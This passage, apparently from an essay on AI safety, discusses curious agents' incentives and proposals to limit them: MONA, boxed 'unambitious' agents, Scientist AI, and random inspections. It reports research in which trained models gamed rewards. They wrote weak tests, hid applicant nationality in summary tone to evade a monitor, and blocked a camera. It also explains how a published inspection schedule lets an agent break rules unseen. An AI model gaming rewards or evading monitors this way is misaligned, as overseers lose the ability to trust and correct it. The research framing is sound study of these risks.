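| The fault, after a reading from the q = 0.1 instrument | 0.469 | 0.469 |
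| The fault, before any reading from the q = 0.5 instrument | 1 | 0 |
| The director's rule, before the agent's only request | 0.5 | 0 |
| The technician's schedule, before a hundred experiments | about 23 | 0 |
| How to halve the daily chance of a shutdown while computing π | 10 more days of digits | 0 |

A one-step horizon removes the demand for knowledge that only helps the agent gain access or avoid being switched off. It leaves the demand for anything that is itself evidence about Z, including an answer key if the agent can get one in a single action.

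A short horizon may also delay an interest without preventing it. Suppose again that a thousand questions depend on one q = 0.1 instrument with a single lasting fault. The one-step agent takes a reading for the first question. It then takes one for the second, because a reading yields 0.531 bits and an inspection only 0.469. An inspection would now settle both questions and yield 0.938 bits, compared with 0.531 for a third reading, so the agent inspects the instrument. It didn't plan to improve a general tool, but its doubts about the two questions together made the inspection worthwhile.

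A capable agent can also fit a whole plan into one action. If the agent can submit a program that inspects the q = 0.5 instrument and then reads it, the agent earns a full bit in one step. How much the restriction limits the agent therefore depends on how the designers define a step.

### Letting the overseer look ahead

An agent that never prepares is of little use for research. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to get some of the foresight back. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent chooses the action with the highest

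reward now + expected later rewards,

and a MONA agent chooses the action with the highest

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. It must not depend on what happens afterwards.

With the q = 0.5 instrument, an overseer who understands the problem could assign the inspection an approval of 0.9, the discounted value of the reading that follows. The one-step agent then inspects, reads and learns Z. If the overseer doesn't know that instruments can be faulty, the agent never starts. The overseer can also withhold approval for studying the director. But after a reading from the q = 0.1 instrument, the agent will inspect it even with zero approval, and only an approval below −0.469 would prevent this.

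Farquhar and colleagues used influence diagrams to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present situation, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action, but not by preparing a deception that would benefit it only later.

Researchers tested MONA on three small tasks that invite cheating over several steps. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and earned a reward that depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests so simple that bad programs could pass. With the same rewards, MONA produced a model that earned less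 reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without that information.

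The third task was a simple grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box so that it could score with both. A one-step agent with good approval scored once and stopped. Only the long-horizon agent benefits from knowing what the camera can see, because it can use that knowledge to earn a second reward.

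The cheating came back when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what a fixed copy of the decision-making model did with each summary. The agent learned to write summaries that influenced the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. They warn that a prediction market could fail similarly. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

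MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs. It also removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model that acquired long-term aims in some other way could still pursue them.

In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes objects that a safe AI of this kind would achieve too little, because an AI with no preferences about the future won't do anything of note and a less cautious company's AI will outcompete it. Farquhar and colleagues partly agree. They think MONA could hardly have learned one of the moves that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took the move for a blunder, and no overseer would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems.

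For a curious agent, the loss would be greatest when useful knowledge comes from an unexpected source. An overseer who didn't know that tree rings record the Sun's past activity would see no reason to approve a study of cedars. The agent could explain the connection first, but Farquhar and colleagues note that explanations also give it more chances to win undeserved approval. Byrnes's objection is therefore strong for discoveries that surprise everyone, but weaker for research whose steps an expert can recognise as sensible.

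### A sealed room

Byrnes discussed the same idea in 2023, under an older name, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He lists boxing the AI while it thinks as one of the main ingredients. This isolation limits what the agent can do with its knowledge.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) made this into a theorem in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent is an earlier version of the one that explores by handing control to a human mentor. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the two exchange text. The agent tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn nothing. The agent's rewards for the episode are therefore final by the time its actions can affect the outside world.

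The agent has to learn that this is so, but its experience isn't enough to show it. The agent might believe that its reward is whatever the operator enters, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory, and both beliefs fit everything it has seen. If it holds the second belief, it might think it worthwhile to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number.

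Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent prefer models that need little memory during an episode. Before it has any evidence, the agent gives a model a weight proportional to

β^ℓ,

where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model may use within an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. At β = ½, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the weight. A model that follows events outside while the door is shut should need extra cells, whereas one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens doesn't.

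The theorem rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the hypotheses the agent considers include the true description of the world and of the mentor's behaviour. The second is that any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent's actions affect its rewards through the outside world needs more memory than the true model. Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually stops using such models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The agent is also proven to eventually earn at least as much reward as its mentor would. The only evidence offered for the memory assumption is indirect. Among better-than-median programs on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

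The theorem removes the agent's reason to change the outside world, but not its reasons to know about it. Cohen and colleagues point out that an advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists without ever observing it. The operator also becomes much more important, because if we put an agent with domain-restricted curiosity in the room, everything it learns about Z during an episode comes from what she types. If she is as unreliable as the chemist, the agent has just as much reason to understand her, and it has nobody else to ask.

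The original agent has a similar interest in its operator, because she decides its reward. It benefits from convincing her that a solution is right, whether or not it is. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure safe enough to fix by trial and error. After a faulty proposal, a team could ask the agent for the best argument against the next one, and gradually become better judges. But this assumes that nobody first causes serious harm in the outside world by acting on a faulty proposal, and the agent has no reason to prevent that.

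Isolation also makes experiments difficult. To test a solar cell in the heat chamber, the operator must leave the room, which ends the episode. The agent therefore gains nothing from the result and has no reason to suggest the test unless the operator rewards the suggestion itself, as a MONA overseer would.

Greater capability alone doesn't weaken the argument, because an agent that understood every dependency would also understand that outside events come too late to matter. But the theorem applies only in the limit and doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe, and the algorithm is far too demanding to run. The containment must also hold, and OpenAI's did not in ExploitGym.

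### Answering without seeking

An AI system without goals would have no demand for knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called "Scientist AI". The paper argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it would act only by giving probabilities in answer to questions. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use these theories to work out how likely an answer is.

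This design does not limit what the system knows. The system would treat the chemist's report that a cell will last twenty years as evidence that she said so, and then infer why she said it. With the numbers from the earlier example, it would give a 71 per cent chance that the report is true and a 57 per cent chance that she has a sales bonus. It would understand her as well as a curious agent does, but would have no reason to find out whether she has the bonus.

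Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the work, founded LawZero to build such a system. The organisation started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presented a formal safety argument with two requirements. The training data must distinguish what someone claimed from what someone measured or proved. Training must also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, so the system has no incentive to make one outcome more likely than another.

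A proof shows that, under assumptions about training and the rarity of dangerous predictors, training is unlikely to produce one. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training pushes it to do so. Suppose a disaster required twenty underestimates, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening by accident. If they were independent, the chance of all twenty would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a gap in the data that hid one kind of harm could cause all twenty at once. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes of this sort, or people who misuse the system. It also specifies what the labelling of claims and measurements must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it.

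Goals could return when the system helps choose experiments. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper suggests generating experiments with a probability that rises with their expected information gain, and letting people carry them out. If the designers count only gains about Z, the score equals the restricted curiosity reward. After a reading from the q = 0.1 instrument, "inspect the instrument" scores 0.469.

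The system scores each experiment by estimating what it would reveal if somebody performed it. The heat chamber and the lamp therefore both score a full bit whatever the director's rule is, and neither knowing the rule nor making a more persuasive request would raise either score. The director can choose the experiment she allows. If the score also accounted for the chance that she would refuse, the best proposal would be the one most likely to win her approval.

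Like the curiosity reward, the score does not account for harm, so the proposal includes a separate check that blocks harmful experiments. The 2025 paper also warns that the system might tamper with its sources of information, and recommends excluding such tampering from the experiments the system may consider.

If a laboratory automatically ran the top-scoring experiment and fed the result back, the whole arrangement would behave like the one-step curious agent. If the laboratory scored whole sequences of experiments and allowed for refusals, the arrangement would again have a use for the director's rule. Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent people from building the predictor into an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which an agent might propose a software patch and the predictor would forecast its consequences, and recommends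 independent verification and operational controls.

The objection therefore holds for a closed loop but is weaker when people choose from a list. In that case the scientists supply the drive to find the answer and also have to do the work. This slows research down, and a competitor could save time by closing the loop.

### Telling the agent in advance

Designers can also leave the agent's curiosity unchanged and answer its outside questions before it starts. Suppose they test its instrument and tell it that there is no fault. If the agent is certain that they are right, the reading settles Z and an inspection is worth nothing. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they are wrong, knowing whether there is a fault is worth 0.081 bits instead of 0.469, a fall of more than four-fifths. However, the agent now has a reason to learn how carefully the designers ran their test.

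This remaining doubt matters more when many questions depend on the same instrument. Over a thousand questions, knowing about a lasting fault would still be worth 81 units. If an inspection uses up 0.3 units, the agent would have reason to inspect the instrument until the designers got its doubt below about 1 in 58,000. A calibration certificate rarely justifies that much confidence. Fitting several instruments of different designs would help more, because the agent could compare their readings without investigating any of them.

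Vetted sources work similarly. If the designers obtain the chemist's private measurement and check it, the agent doesn't need to persuade her or work out her motives. The designers could instead label each entry as a claim or a measurement, as in the training data proposed for the Scientist AI. This is easier, but the agent still has to judge the claims. Vetting takes people's time, and a vetted library leaves out evidence that nobody thought to include.

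Rules are the easiest thing to supply, because the director only has to publish hers. But publishing the technician's schedule as well would be a mistake, since an agent willing to use the forbidden lamp would then know when to do it. The designers need a check that still works when the agent knows all about it.

The designers could decide at random, at the start of each run, whether to inspect it. If the chance of an inspection is p, the lamp is worth 1 − p to an agent willing to break the rule, while the permitted heat chamber is worth 0.531. Any p above 0.469 makes the heat chamber the better choice. If the agent can't predict or influence the random choice, the designers can tell it exactly how this works, because there is no schedule for it to learn.

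Choosing questions with formal answers further reduces an agent's need for general knowledge. Evan Hubinger's "STEM AI", one of the plans in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), is a system trained only on abstract problems in mathematics, science and engineering. It would not need to model people, and its developers would inspect its workings to make sure it wasn't modeling anything outside those problems.

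Even abstract puzzles reveal something about their authors, so formal checking strengthens this plan. If the designers reward only a proof that passes a checker, the agent earns nothing just by guessing what a fair examiner would set, as in the triangle problem. The guess still helps the agent choose which seven angles to try first, so knowledge of the examiner remains somewhat useful, but it can't replace the mathematics.

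The main drawback is that few questions have answers a program can check. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI systems helped produce within ten days in November, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity. A proof checker can confirm the proof, but testing whether gravity works as the framework describes would take measurements, so the agent would again need instruments and the people who run them. Finding out how long a solar cell lasts also takes measurements.

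An agent can have a use for the outside world even when its question is formal. If the designers told the agent that computes digits of π the price of electricity in advance, it wouldn't have to look up the price, but it would still have a reason to get electricity. For questions like this, the designers would also have to fix the agent's resources and make sure that nothing it learns could help it get more.
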